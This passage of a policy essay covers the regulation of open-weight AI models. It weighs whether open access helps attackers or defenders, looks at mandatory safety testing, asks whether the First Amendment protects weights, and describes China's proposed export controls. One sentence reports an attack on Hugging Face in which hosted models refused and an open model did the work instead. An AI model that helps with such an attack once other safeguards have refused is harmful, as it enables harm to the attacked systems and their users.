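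Their main factual disagreement is about who benefits from wide access. The letter predicts that defenders will, while Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to, particularly in biology. The attack on Hugging Face gives the letter some support, because hosted models refused to help and an open one did the work. Amodei's view also has some support, because vaccinating a population takes much longer than the days needed to repair a server. The answer probably differs by field, which is a reason to prefer tests for specific dangers over a single rule about model weights.

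Mandatory tests could still limit open models more than Amodei's wording suggests. A developer whose closed model fails can add a filter and try again, but a filter does little to make open weights safer. A test with the same pass mark for both would in effect keep the most dangerous models closed. That may be right, but the argument is then about where to set the pass mark. Amodei also admits that testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to agree.

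Others want the government to support open models as well as test them. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes making safer open-weight models a national priority, so that the world does not have to rely on Chinese ones. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that new policies impeding domestic open models are the greatest threat to America's lead in AI. Hedlin's plan would fit with the research on filtering training data, although those defences have so far been easy to undo.

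#### Does free speech protect weights?

An American law requiring a licence to publish weights could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment covers computer source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. That argument is harder to make for weights. Researchers publish them to share their work, but people cannot read billions of numbers as they read code, and most users only want to run them.

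Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, concludes that the question is unsettled and that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It required the censor to decide quickly, to go to court to stop a film, and to prove that the film was unprotected. Under similar rules, an unexplained letter like the one Anthropic received in June would not be enough to block publication of a model. The government would have to show its evidence, which would slow it down in an emergency but make it harder to punish a company for political reasons.

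#### China's own restrictions

While US policymakers debated whether to keep Chinese models out, the Chinese government was considering limits on foreign access to them. By July, its Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss such limits for their best models, possibly including a ban on publishing them, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging system with three levels. Developers could release basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones in China.

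On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers installing a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but exempts access through a developer's interface. People abroad could therefore still use such a model, but only as a service.

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open models, and considers what this would mean for countries that want control over their own AI. Open release was still possible in late October. By then, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for publishing models and licensing them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). But the registration requirement lets the government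 refuse a release.

The open ecosystem could therefore change course faster than its popularity suggests, because so many of its best models come from companies subject to one government. If those companies stopped releasing open models, users would have to turn to developers in other countries for new ones. By Raschka's figures, the best American open model is nearly three months further behind than the best Chinese one.
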